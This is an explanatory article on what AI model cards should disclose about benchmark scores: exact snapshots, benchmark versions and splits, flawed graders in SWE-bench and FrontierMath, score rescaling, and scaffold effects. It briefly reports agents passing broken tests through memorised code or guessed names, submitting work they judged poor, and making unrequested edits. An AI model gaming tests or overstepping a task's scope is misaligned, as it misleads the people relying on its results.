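# What an AI model card should disclose about its benchmark scores

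## What a model card is and what a benchmark score in it refers to

A model card is a document in which the developer of an AI model describes the model, its intended uses and its test results. Most of these results are benchmark scores, usually percentages, that summarize how the model did on a fixed set of tasks. Buyers, regulators and researchers use the scores to judge what a model can do and whether it outperforms its rivals. How well the scores support those judgments depends on what else the developer discloses about the test. The original design for model cards covered only part of that information.

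### From a two-page record to a 200-page report

The term "model card" comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, worried that organisations were using machine learning in hiring, medicine and policing with very little information about how well it worked. People tended to discover errors after being affected by them. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, and later showed with collaborators that such systems did worse on darker-skinned women. Electronics manufacturers publish datasheets on how their components perform under different test conditions. The paper proposed a similar record for models, one or two pages long and divided into nine sections.

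The card's sections are model details (developer, date, version, type), intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are things that might affect performance, such as the age of the person in a photograph, the camera or the lighting. The main purpose was to get developers to break results down by group instead of publishing one average. In a sample card for a smile detector, the breakdown showed that the model was unusually likely to label older men as smiling when they were not. A second sample card gave results for versions 1 and 5 of a classifier that rates how toxic a comment is. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 treated groups more evenly. Without a version number, readers would not have known which version a score referred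 to.

Several fields in the 2018 template affect how to read a score. The developer should name the test data and explain the choice, describe any preprocessing, give the threshold at which a number becomes a yes or a no, and state how it estimated uncertainty (an average of five runs, for example). These details describe nearly the whole test for a smile detector, which takes in a photograph and outputs a number. Testing a model that spends hours writing software also requires instructions, tools and time limits, and the template has no field for them. Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Eval Factsheets* that model cards include metrics but offer no structured way to document how the developer obtained them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly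 enough to prevent misleading results.

Researchers at Meta proposed a companion to the model card, called the system card, in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022). It would describe the components of a whole product and how they interact. They reasoned that the same image classifier may flag harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, so a description of the classifier alone leaves out much of what matters. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the same division in *AI System Disclosures* (2024). A model card covers one model's performance and context, while a system card covers an entire system, often several models working together.

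Developers have not kept to it. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* covers the model's capabilities and limitations, tests under the company's Preparedness Framework (its policy on severe risks) and assessments by outside organisations. The AI Research Center's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) describes the label as not yet standardised and identifies a third kind of document, the evaluation report, which records a single inquiry: the question, exactly what was tested, the procedure, the result and how much confidence the result deserves. A benchmark score is a claim of this third kind, whatever the document containing it is called. Cards for frontier models, the most capable of their time, now tend to combine all three kinds of material.

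Model cards have also grown much longer. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, an article in the newsletter Free Systems, gathered 22 model and system cards in September 2026. Together with supporting release pages and evaluation reports, these came to roughly 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, though that average evidently leaves out some shorter documents, since the total divided by 22 is under 22,000. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs past page 200, with the capability benchmarks starting around page 166. Anthropic also publishes short summaries of its cards in its *Transparency Hub* (2026). The scores are still hard to compare because, as Campsie and colleagues point out, two developers may report the same benchmark but use different versions, tools or settings.

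### One coding task, from prompt to pass or fail

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a task is one problem with defined inputs and a defined test of success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, describes a typical task in which the model must fix a website login that accepts an empty password.

The run starts with a prompt that describes the bug and a copy of the site's code. A language model only produces text, so a program called a scaffold, or harness, opens and changes the code for it. The scaffold gives the model instructions and a list of tools for reading files, editing files and running commands. The model outputs a request to read the files that handle logins, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the contents. The model then outputs requests to edit the code and run some tests, receives an error message and tries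 another edit. This loop continues until the model stops or reaches a limit on time, steps or tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write).

The grader then decides whether the attempt succeeded. It can be a person, another AI model or, as here, a pair of small test programs. One submits an empty password, the other submits no password value, and both check that the login is refused. The result depends on the final code, so the attempt fails if the login still opens, even if the model claims in its closing message to have fixed it. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that draws on real bug reports from Python projects, also requires that the new code not break tests that passed before.

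A trial is one attempt at one task. A model's output can vary between runs, so testers usually run several trials of each task and average the results. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of engineering and scientific work at the command line, has 66 tasks. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 ten times on each task, for a total of 660 trials, and reported a score of 60.9%. If every trial is scored as pass or fail, that score corresponds to about 402 passes.

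A split is a named part of a benchmark with its own score, such as the algebra problems in a mathematics test. A model snapshot is one fixed state of a model. Developers save many snapshots during training, along with variants such as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so a reader can't tell from a product name which one was tested. Anthropic states in its card that the results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise.

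### A score belongs to the whole test arrangement

Suppose the model closes the login hole and also improves a comment in a neighbouring file. The same work passes under the SWE-bench rule but fails on FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition. FrontierCode is meant to measure whether a project could accept the work without human edits, so it counts any change to a file outside the task's scope as a failure, even when the change is correct.

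The same goes for the other parts of the test, and so a score is a property of the whole arrangement. As a formula:

score = f(model snapshot, benchmark version and split, scaffold, run settings, grader, date)

The notation lists the conditions that have to stay fixed for a score to have a definite meaning, though nobody can write out f and calculate it. Even under fixed conditions, the score will vary from run to run, so the figure in a model card is an estimate and needs an error margin.

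Leaderboards and cards usually reduce all this to a model, a benchmark and a number. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this omits, using the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH. MATH is a family of tests that includes MATH-500. The figure is accuracy on the advanced mathematics split of MATH-500, as that benchmark appears in a collection by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Model names need the same care, since different sources use "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4".

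Each missing term does its own damage:

- With no model snapshot, a buyer cannot tell whether the product on sale is the thing the developer tested.
- With no benchmark version or split, two scores under one name may come from different questions; at the same effort setting, Fable 5.1 scored 63.6% on the Extended portion of FrontierCode 1.1 and 50.9% on the Main portion.
- If the developer leaves out the scaffold, readers will credit the model with work that the software around it did, or blame it for that software's faults.
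- If the run settings are missing, a result that took maximum reasoning effort and a great deal of computation can pass for what an ordinary user would get.
- Without a description of the grader, nobody can separate wrong answers from good answers that the grader rejected, which Anthropic found among Fable 5.1's failures on the coding benchmark DeepSWE.
- And without a date, readers cannot work out whether the model or the tasks have changed since, or how long the answers had been online where a model could learn them.

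A developer that reports a model's weights but omits its safeguards has not fully identified the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, but different safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity that Mythos 5.1 will do for vetted customers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The safeguards are the likely cause of the difference, since the benchmark includes computational biology, but chance could also have contributed. Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each score, so the 5.1-point difference is roughly twice its own standard error.

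### Reproducing, comparing and predicting

How much of the formula readers need depends on whether they want to reproduce the score, compare it with another score, or predict how the model will perform at work. A card can give enough detail for one of these purposes but not for the others.

Reproducing a score has the most requirements. Someone rerunning a test needs access to the same snapshot, tasks, grading code, scaffold and settings. They also need to know how much the score varies between runs to tell whether a slightly different result confirms the original. The Terminal-Bench results are an example of a successful check. Anthropic measured 52.3% for Claude Opus 5 and 42.0% for Claude Fable 5. The benchmark's public leaderboard lists 51.8% and 44.5%, from runs with the same scaffold (Anthropic's Claude Code) but fewer trials. Anthropic treats both differences as noise, which is reasonable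 given the error margins. Without published margins, the 2.5-point difference for Fable 5 would be hard to interpret.

Comparing models' scores requires matching test conditions, but those conditions need not all be public. FrontierSWE v2, from the company Proximal, is a set of 34 very long engineering and research tasks. Proximal uses its own scaffold for every model, sets reasoning effort to the maximum and runs each task five times. On a scale from 0 to 1, Fable 5.1 scored 0.57, Opus 5 scored 0.52 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.32. Readers who can't rerun the tests can still learn something from the ranking, although the shared scaffold may suit some models better than others.

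The Terminal-Bench figures are a weaker basis for ranking developers. Fable 5.1's 55.8% came from Anthropic's own runs with Claude Code, while GPT-5.6 Sol's 37.3% came from the public leaderboard, where the model ran in OpenAI's Codex software. Each score measures a model together with its scaffold, so readers can't tell from the scores alone how much of the 18.5-point gap is due to the models. Anthropic names both scaffolds, so a careful reader can see this problem. Still, the gap is large and both models ran at maximum effort, so Fable 5.1 may well be the better model for this work.

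To predict how a model will perform on their own work, buyers need to know how closely the benchmark's tasks resemble that work, how the model failed, and how consistently it succeeded. Even a perfect rerun of the benchmark would not supply this information. An average score can mislead about consistency. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The types of failure can also affect which settings a buyer chooses. Fable 5.1's FrontierCode score peaks at medium effort and then drops, even though its rate of correct solutions keeps rising, because at higher effort the model makes more small changes that nobody asked for, such as an edit to a documentation page. A team that wants to merge the work untouched should therefore probably stay at medium, while a team that reviews every change by hand might choose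 a higher effort setting than the overall score suggests.

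## Naming the exact model, benchmark version, split and date

A benchmark's name often covers several tests. Since 2023, for instance, developers have reported "SWE-bench" scores on at least three sets of coding tasks, and the same model can do well on one set and badly on another.

### From SWE-bench to SWE-Bench Pro

Each task in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, starts from a bug report that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to produce a change that passes tests it cannot see, which the programmers submitted with their own repair. Because they wrote these tests to check that one repair, some tests rejected other correct solutions, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It also reports that some bug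 reports were too vague to act on, and that some tests could fail just because of the operating system or Python version.

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. The company recruited 93 Python developers, had three of them review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set with the best open-source scaffold of the time, which had reached 16% on the original. The higher score came largely from the change of questions. Verified has fewer unfair tasks than the original and quite possibly fewer hard ones, since the reviewers judged that 196 of the 500 would take a developer under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

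SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in September 2025, is a separate benchmark with longer tasks and more languages than just Python. Verdent's *What Is SWE-bench Pro*, a guide for software teams, lists 1,865 tasks in three splits: 731 public, 858 held out and 276 private. When Pro was released, most leading models scored over 70% on SWE-Bench Verified. The two best models on Pro's public tasks, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 23.3% and 23.1%, according to Scale Labs.

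"SWE-Bench Pro, public split" does not fully identify a test. On 9 February 2026, the maintainers of Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* wrote in the notes to its code that they had removed some unit tests, including tests that required the year to be 2025. The same solution to the same task could pass such a test in December 2025 and would fail it in January 2026. Scale AI's results page calculates error margins from 730 problems, one fewer than the public split contains. It also lists GPT-5 at 36.3%, 13 points above its launch score with the same scaffold, from a run that allowed up to 250 turns and had no cost limit. A card that quotes either score needs to give the date and the conditions.

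### Tests that reject correct solutions

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws.

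In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details that the bug report didn't specify. For example, one task is to make Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, produce diagrams that take account of type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the report, so a working solution that uses a different name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for behaviour that the report didn't describe. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but the original programmers had fixed three at once and their tests cover all three. A further 5.1% had other problems.

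The 59.4% is the share of faulty tasks among the 138 that OpenAI audited, not among all 500 in the benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks (49 too narrow, 26 too wide and 7 other) make up about 16% of the 500. OpenAI chose the 138 because o3 struggled with them, and such a group is likely to contain more tasks with unfair tests. The rate among the other 362 is probably much lower, because o3 solved those consistently, which shows that their tests accept at least one solution. Some of those tests may be too lenient, though, and an audit that starts from a model's failures would tend to miss that.

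If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% would have solved nearly all the others. The actual limit is less certain, because OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, apparently with the help of memorised material. Still, reporting a Verified score on a card without mentioning the audit can lead readers to assume that 100% is attainable and to blame the model for some failures caused by the tests.

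### How a score can exceed the share of sound tasks

OpenAI moved to reporting Pro's public split, then audited that too later in 2026 and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the split. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the split's tasks are broken.

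The 30% figure for Pro is a share of the whole split, but the 59.4% figure for Verified is a share of only the tasks that o3 found difficult, so comparing them can make Pro look cleaner than Verified. Comparing 30% with 16% is better but still rough, because OpenAI selected the suspect tasks differently in the two audits and, for Pro, also counted tests that were too easy to pass.

The best score on Pro's public split had by then reached 80.3%. Only 72.6% of the tasks were sound by the pipeline's count, and only 65.9% by the engineers' count. A model can score higher than these figures because some of the tasks OpenAI calls broken have low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature and let an incomplete solution pass.

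But low coverage does not explain the whole gap. If the top model attempted all 731 tasks, 80.3% means about 587 passes. The engineers' count leaves 482 sound tasks, and they chose low coverage as the most common issue in 9.4% of the split, or about 69 tasks. A model that passed all of these would have 551 passes, which is 36 short, or 26 short using the pipeline's figures. So the top model presumably also passed a few dozen tasks whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were incomplete or misleading. It could have done that by guessing the name a test required or by reproducing code from its training data. A model can therefore either pass or fail a task that is broken in OpenAI's sense, and neither result is good evidence of what the model can do.

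### Rescaling scores for faulty questions

An evaluator who knows the error rate can try to correct for it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, has done this for FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. The first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4.

Epoch AI originally estimated that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems contained an error, based on second reviews of a random sample. In May 2026, it announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The second version, released on 12 June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The final error rate is about eight times the first estimate, so a developer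 that cites a benchmark's error rate should also say who looked for the errors and how.

Epoch AI combines scores from 59 benchmarks into a single index. When a benchmark has a known error rate, it stretches the scores so that the highest attainable one becomes 100%. With e as the share of faulty problems, the rule is:

adjusted score = raw score / (1 − e)

Epoch AI uses an error rate of 43% for Tiers 1–3 of the first version of FrontierMath. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a raw score of 38% on those tiers for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Dividing 0.38 by 0.57 (1 − 0.43) gives an adjusted score of about 67%.

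This calculation assumes that the model got no credit on any faulty problem. All its correct answers then came from the 57% of problems that were sound, and 67% is its success rate on those. If the grader did accept its answers on some share q of the faulty problems, the success rate on the sound ones is lower:

success rate on sound problems = (raw score − e × q) / (1 − e)

With q at 10%, Gemini 3 Pro's figure drops from 67% to 59%.

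For FrontierMath the assumption seems reasonable, if not exact. The answers are usually specific numbers or formulas, so a model that correctly solves a misstated problem will rarely match the answer key. On one of the public problems, several models correctly answered the question as Epoch had worded it, but received no credit because the wording was wrong. The assumption clearly fails for SWE-Bench Pro, because models pass many of the broken tasks. Dividing 80.3% by the engineers' 65.9% gives 122%, an impossible score.

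A rescaled score may also differ from what the model would get on the corrected benchmark, since the repaired problems may be easier or harder than the ones that needed no repair, so rerunning the model gives better evidence. Epoch AI lists the two versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks, and when a model has scores on both, the index includes only the score from the newer version.

Comparing scores across benchmark versions without adjustment can mislead. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leads the second version with 87% on Tiers 1–3. That is 49 points above Gemini 3 Pro's raw score on the first version but only about 20 points above its rescaled score. Epoch found that models ranked in a similar order on both versions but all scored higher on the second. An old ranking may therefore still be useful even when the old percentages are not.

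Smaller revisions can also move scores. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a fault in its grader for one Tier 4 problem and an error in the wording of another. After the repairs, GPT-5.2 Pro had both right. Epoch normally scores Tier 4 on 48 private problems, so the repairs alone could have raised the model's score by about four points. Epoch numbered the revised version 1.1.4. Two months earlier, it had moved to version 1.1.0 when it gave models ten times as many tokens per problem. It reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models, so older models kept scores from the smaller budget. The full version number beside each score would show readers that the models had different token limits, but "FrontierMath v1" would not.

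### Partial runs and rewritten questions

Developers do not always run the whole benchmark. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems, as Epoch AI notes in a review of how benchmarking goes wrong.

If a model is tested on 477 of the 500 tasks and passes 334, it scores 70%. Its score on the full 500 could range from 66.8%, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, to 71.4%, if it passed them all. That 4.6-point range equals the missing share of the benchmark. The true effect is probably much smaller, since a task that won't run on a company's servers need not be unusually hard or easy for the model. But the best score on Verified rose by only 6 points in the six months before OpenAI's audit, so even a point or two can matter when models are close.

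Evaluators also leave out different tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch uses the 484 tasks it has validated on its own systems. Its scores and those from OpenAI's 477 tasks therefore come from overlapping but different sets. Readers can't work out the scores on the shared tasks from the two percentages alone, but they could if both organisations published the identifier and result for each task they ran.

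With careful naming, a reader can tell from the names alone that two FrontierMath scores come from different problem sets. OpenAI reported its o3 results on 180 problems called `frontiermath-2024-11-26`, while Epoch AI was using 290 problems called `frontiermath-2025-02-28-private`. The reader still can't tell from the names how much this affected the scores. Epoch AI says its results may also have differed because OpenAI used a more powerful scaffold or more computation during the test.

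A developer can also keep a benchmark's name but change its questions. ProtocolQA, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests knowledge of biology laboratory procedures with multiple-choice questions. For its report on o3, OpenAI made the questions open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, cites this as an example of a change that can improve a test but that outsiders can follow only if the developer documents it well.

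Random guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options scores 25% on average, so a raw score of 40% is only a fifth of the way from chance to perfection. Epoch AI adjusts for this in its index by setting the score for random guessing to zero. The adjusted score still isn't equivalent to a score on open-answer questions, because the options can also contain clues. McCaslin and colleagues cite research suggesting that performance on the two formats may correlate poorly. A program can grade a multiple-choice answer by matching a letter to an answer key, but a person or another model has to judge an open answer, such as a paragraph about a laboratory procedure, and that judgement can be wrong.

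The STREAM standard recommends that developers state how many items the model attempted, how many the full test contains and how they chose the subset. A random half of a test and the hardest half are both "50% of the items", but they will give very different scores. A developer that departs from the benchmark designer's recommended method should say so and briefly explain why. OpenAI explained the change to ProtocolQA, but someone could still copy the score into a table under the original name.

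### A five-part path for each score

A stricter naming system would make such mix-ups less likely. Reuel and colleagues propose in *Evaluation Cards* that every reported score should have a path with five levels:

1. The family is a group of related benchmarks, such as SWE-bench.
2. The composite is a named collection that presents several benchmarks together, such as the Artificial Analysis Index. Many benchmarks don't belong to one, and this level can then stay empty.
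3. The benchmark is the individual test, such as SWE-Bench Pro.
4. The split might be the public tasks, or the questions in one programming language.
5. The metric is the rule that turns results into a number, such as the share of tasks solved at the first attempt.

Reuel and colleagues work through a record from HELM Capabilities, a five-benchmark composite maintained by a Stanford research centre. A version of GPT-4o has a mean score of 0.634 and scores 0.713 on one of the five, the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro. Someone could quote either number as GPT-4o's HELM score. The proposed system labels the mean as a summary and gives the MMLU-Pro score a separate path. That path also preserves HELM's name for the metric, "COT correct", which refers to answers the model reaches by writing out its reasoning. If the database called the metric "accuracy", readers might compare the score with results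 from models that had to answer without doing so.

Working out what the names refer to after publication is difficult. Reuel and colleagues built software to match the names in published results to a standard list, then checked samples of 200 names of each kind by hand. The software correctly matched 98.3% of models and 86.7% of metrics, but only 77.4% of benchmarks. A developer knows which test it ran and could write down the path in one line, whereas someone else trying to reconstruct it later will often get it wrong.

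The path has no level for the benchmark's version, so the two versions of FrontierMath would share a path unless the database treated them as separate benchmarks, as Epoch does. Scores can also differ widely under the same benchmark name. Three organisations have reported results for GPT-5 on MATH-500 that range from 84.7% to 98.9%. Reuel and colleagues think differences in test setup probably caused the gap. The path would help a reader rule out the simpler explanation, that the organisations used different questions or metrics.

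### The fields a card should include

A model card should name the model as precisely as the benchmark. Reuel and colleagues found two MMLU-Pro scores for "Llama 3.2", 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Meta released models of several sizes under that name, so the two organisations may well have tested different ones. An identifier such as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` shows which release of GPT-4o produced a score. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to also state whether the tested snapshot is identical to the one on sale, and which safeguards were active. If the developer tested only an earlier or unreleased variant, it should estimate how far the released model's abilities differ.

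A card should give at least two dates besides the one in the model's name. The run date is when the test took place, which may be months before the card came out. The training cutoff is the date of the newest material in the model's training data. A reader can compare the cutoff with the date the tasks became public to see whether the model could have learned the answers, though not whether it did.

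One record in the database behind *Evaluation Cards* comes close to what a card should provide. The AI company Writer tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. The record gives the time of the run on 18 April 2026, the name and version of the testing software (wasp 0.3.0), the metric and the location of the question file. The score, 0.8434, is exactly 167 out of 198, which fits a single pass through all the questions. But the question file is a copy, stored in a different account from the one listed in the benchmark's documentation. To confirm that the copy matches the original, a reader would need a commit, the code that identifies a saved version of the files.

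These details belong in the card itself. McCaslin and colleagues give a report no credit for information that appears only in another document, partly because they want outsiders to find the evidence in one place. For each score, a card should include the following fields:

| Field | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Snapshot identifier | The exact model tested, its active safeguards, and whether customers get the same snapshot |
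| Benchmark version or commit | The release number or saved state of the tasks, plus any changes the developer made to them |
| Split | The named part of the benchmark, such as "public" or "Tier 4, private" |
| Items run | The number attempted and the number in the full split, with the reason for any omissions and, where possible, the task identifiers |
| Metric | What counts as a success, and how the developer combined results across tasks and attempts |
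| Grader version | The version of the test suite, or the snapshot and instructions of a model that graded the answers |
| Run date | The day or days on which the test took place |
| Training cutoff | The date of the newest training data, including data from later stages of training |

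## The agent scaffold behind each score

A card could fill in every field in that table and still leave readers unable to interpret an agent's score. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with SEAL, Scale AI's standard scaffold, and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code, according to figures collected in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). With SEAL, the six leading models all scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. Changing the scaffold therefore moved one model's score by 9.5 points, about twice the 4.9-point gap between first and sixth place.

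### The parts of a scaffold

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds on medical tasks, defines a scaffold as three procedures that run a model on a task. Call them C, U and T. One turn of the loop has four steps:

1. C builds the context, which is the text the model receives, from the current state of the task: context = C(state).
2. The model outputs an action in response to that text, usually a request to use a tool.
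3. U carries out the action, collects the result and updates the state: (observation, new state) = U(state, action).
4. T checks the new state and either starts another turn or ends the run.

The model has no direct access to the state, which includes the history of the run, the files, any plan and the remaining budget. If C leaves an error message out of the context, the model can't respond to that error, however capable it is.

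The context starts with the system instructions and tool descriptions, then grows with each action and result. Scaffolds present this history differently, as Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*. One may separate actions, results and errors into labelled fields, while another runs them together as a chat transcript. Long tasks can produce more text than a model can take in at once. The scaffold then has to shorten the history by deleting the oldest parts, replacing them with a summary, or storing them somewhere the model can search.

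An agent scaffold includes both the tools and the rules for handling mistakes. It has to recognise a tool request in the model's output, and the request may be malformed. Some scaffolds repair the request, some return an error so that the model can try again, and some count the whole task as failed. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench comes with one scaffold that ends the task at the first malformed request and another that lets the run continue.

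The scaffold's stopping rule, T, enforces the usual limits and often ends the run when the model submits an answer. A stricter rule might require the tests to pass first.

In ReAct, the simplest common design, a single model repeats this loop of acting and reading the result. Other scaffolds add planning or sub-agents, which are further copies of a model working on part of the task. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes one of its own scaffolds, Triframe, in which an adviser suggests a strategy before every action, several copies propose actions, others rate the proposals, and only the top-rated action is carried out. Claude Code has a simple main loop that can start sub-agents to search the code or plan the next steps. By contrast, *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) describes mini-swe-agent as about 100 lines of code with a command line as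 its only tool and no planning phase.

### One bug in two scaffolds

Suppose a developer runs the same model snapshot in two scaffolds on the login bug from earlier, whose two hidden tests cover an empty password and no password value.

The first scaffold is a plain loop that gives the model a command line. The model prints several long files to find the fault, and one of them shows that a missing password value takes a different route through the code. The model corrects the check for empty passwords and runs the existing tests. The test output pushes the history over its limit, so the scaffold deletes the oldest results, including the file that showed the second route. The model then submits its work. The first hidden test passes but the second fails, so the attempt scores zero.

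In the second scaffold, a sub-agent searches the files and returns a short note that names both routes. The main model writes a plan with an item for each route and makes both edits. A copy of the model then checks the work against the plan. Both hidden tests pass. The model's weights are the same in each run, but only the second scaffold still has the missing-value route in the context at submission.

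The elaborate scaffold could also have scored lower. If the sub-agent's note had left out the second route, the main model would never have received the file that shows it. METR observed similar failures in real runs. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, recognized only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. On a task with a limited number of queries, it used most of them in a script that never printed the results. GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex ended many runs by offering further help to a user who did not exist, which suggests that software designed for conversation may be poorly suited to unattended tests.

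### How far scores move

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The scaffolds were ReAct; a team of planner, actor and rater; and a two-phase design in which the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. Starace registered the hypotheses and methods before collecting data. In each scaffold, each model had three attempts at each of 139 public questions, 53 at Level 1 and 86 at the harder Level 2. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

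Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest swing, from 56% of Level 2 answers right with ReAct to 84% with the planner-actor-rater team. These figures exclude runs that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. Counting those runs as wrong halves the gap from 28 points to 14. The tools also differed, because Starace used the public ReAct code unmodified. It came with a full web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, those two scaffolds, which had identical tools, multiplied Opus's odds of success relative to ReAct by similar factors, about 3.3 and 3.6, so much of the gap could come from the tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 provides cleaner evidence that the loop itself matters. On Level 1 it scored 22.6% with the two-phase design, clearly below its score with the planner-actor-rater team and the same tools.

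Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the data contradicted this. On Level 1, the gap between the best and worst scaffold did shrink with capability, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus. But on Level 2, the gaps for the same models were 26, 22 and 28 points. The Level 2 gap was 17 points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and only 6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a model's family may matter more than its strength. Starace switched reasoning off for every model to control costs, and the pattern might differ with it on.

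Other researchers have found the opposite pattern. Epoch AI considers scaffolds especially important for weaker models, and *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports the same result from Harness-Bench, a benchmark that tests models and scaffolds in combination. The question is open, but Starace's results show that a developer should disclose the scaffold even when its model is strong.

Changing the scaffold may also change which model comes first. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models on τ-bench's retail tasks in all four scaffolds that come with the benchmark. The scores are average rewards, where 1 would mean success on every task:

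| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot (adds worked examples) | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act (actions without written reasoning) | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o ties for first place with the act scaffold and comes last with ReAct. Its score varies by 0.267 across scaffolds, but this is a difference of only four tasks, because each model attempted 15 tasks once with each scaffold. When the researchers reran Sonnet with the tool-calling scaffold without changing anything, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. No model's best and worst scaffolds differ by a statistically significant amount. All three models scored lowest with ReAct, which is suggestive, but the changes in ranking could easily be noise.

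The same researchers found a more extreme problem in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where an agent must collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates, fetched every page and submitted the result, which left the model almost nothing to do. Two leading models each scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. In a later test on one task, seven models submitted identical data with this scaffold. When the researchers made the models do the work themselves and graded the records for accuracy, four models scored 1.000, GPT-4o scored 0.400 and two scored zero. Some of the failures came from having to retype the records for submission, so the new scaffold didn't test judgement alone. Still, readers of the original leaderboard would have had no way to know that the scaffold was doing nearly all the work.

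Scaffolds also have large effects on coding benchmark scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and judged that the scaffold affected performance more than any other choice in the test setup. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) notes that GPT-5's scores on the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard range from 33.9% with Mini-SWE-Agent to 49.6% with Codex. These scores come from separate submissions that may differ in other ways, so the scaffold may not explain the whole 15.7-point difference.

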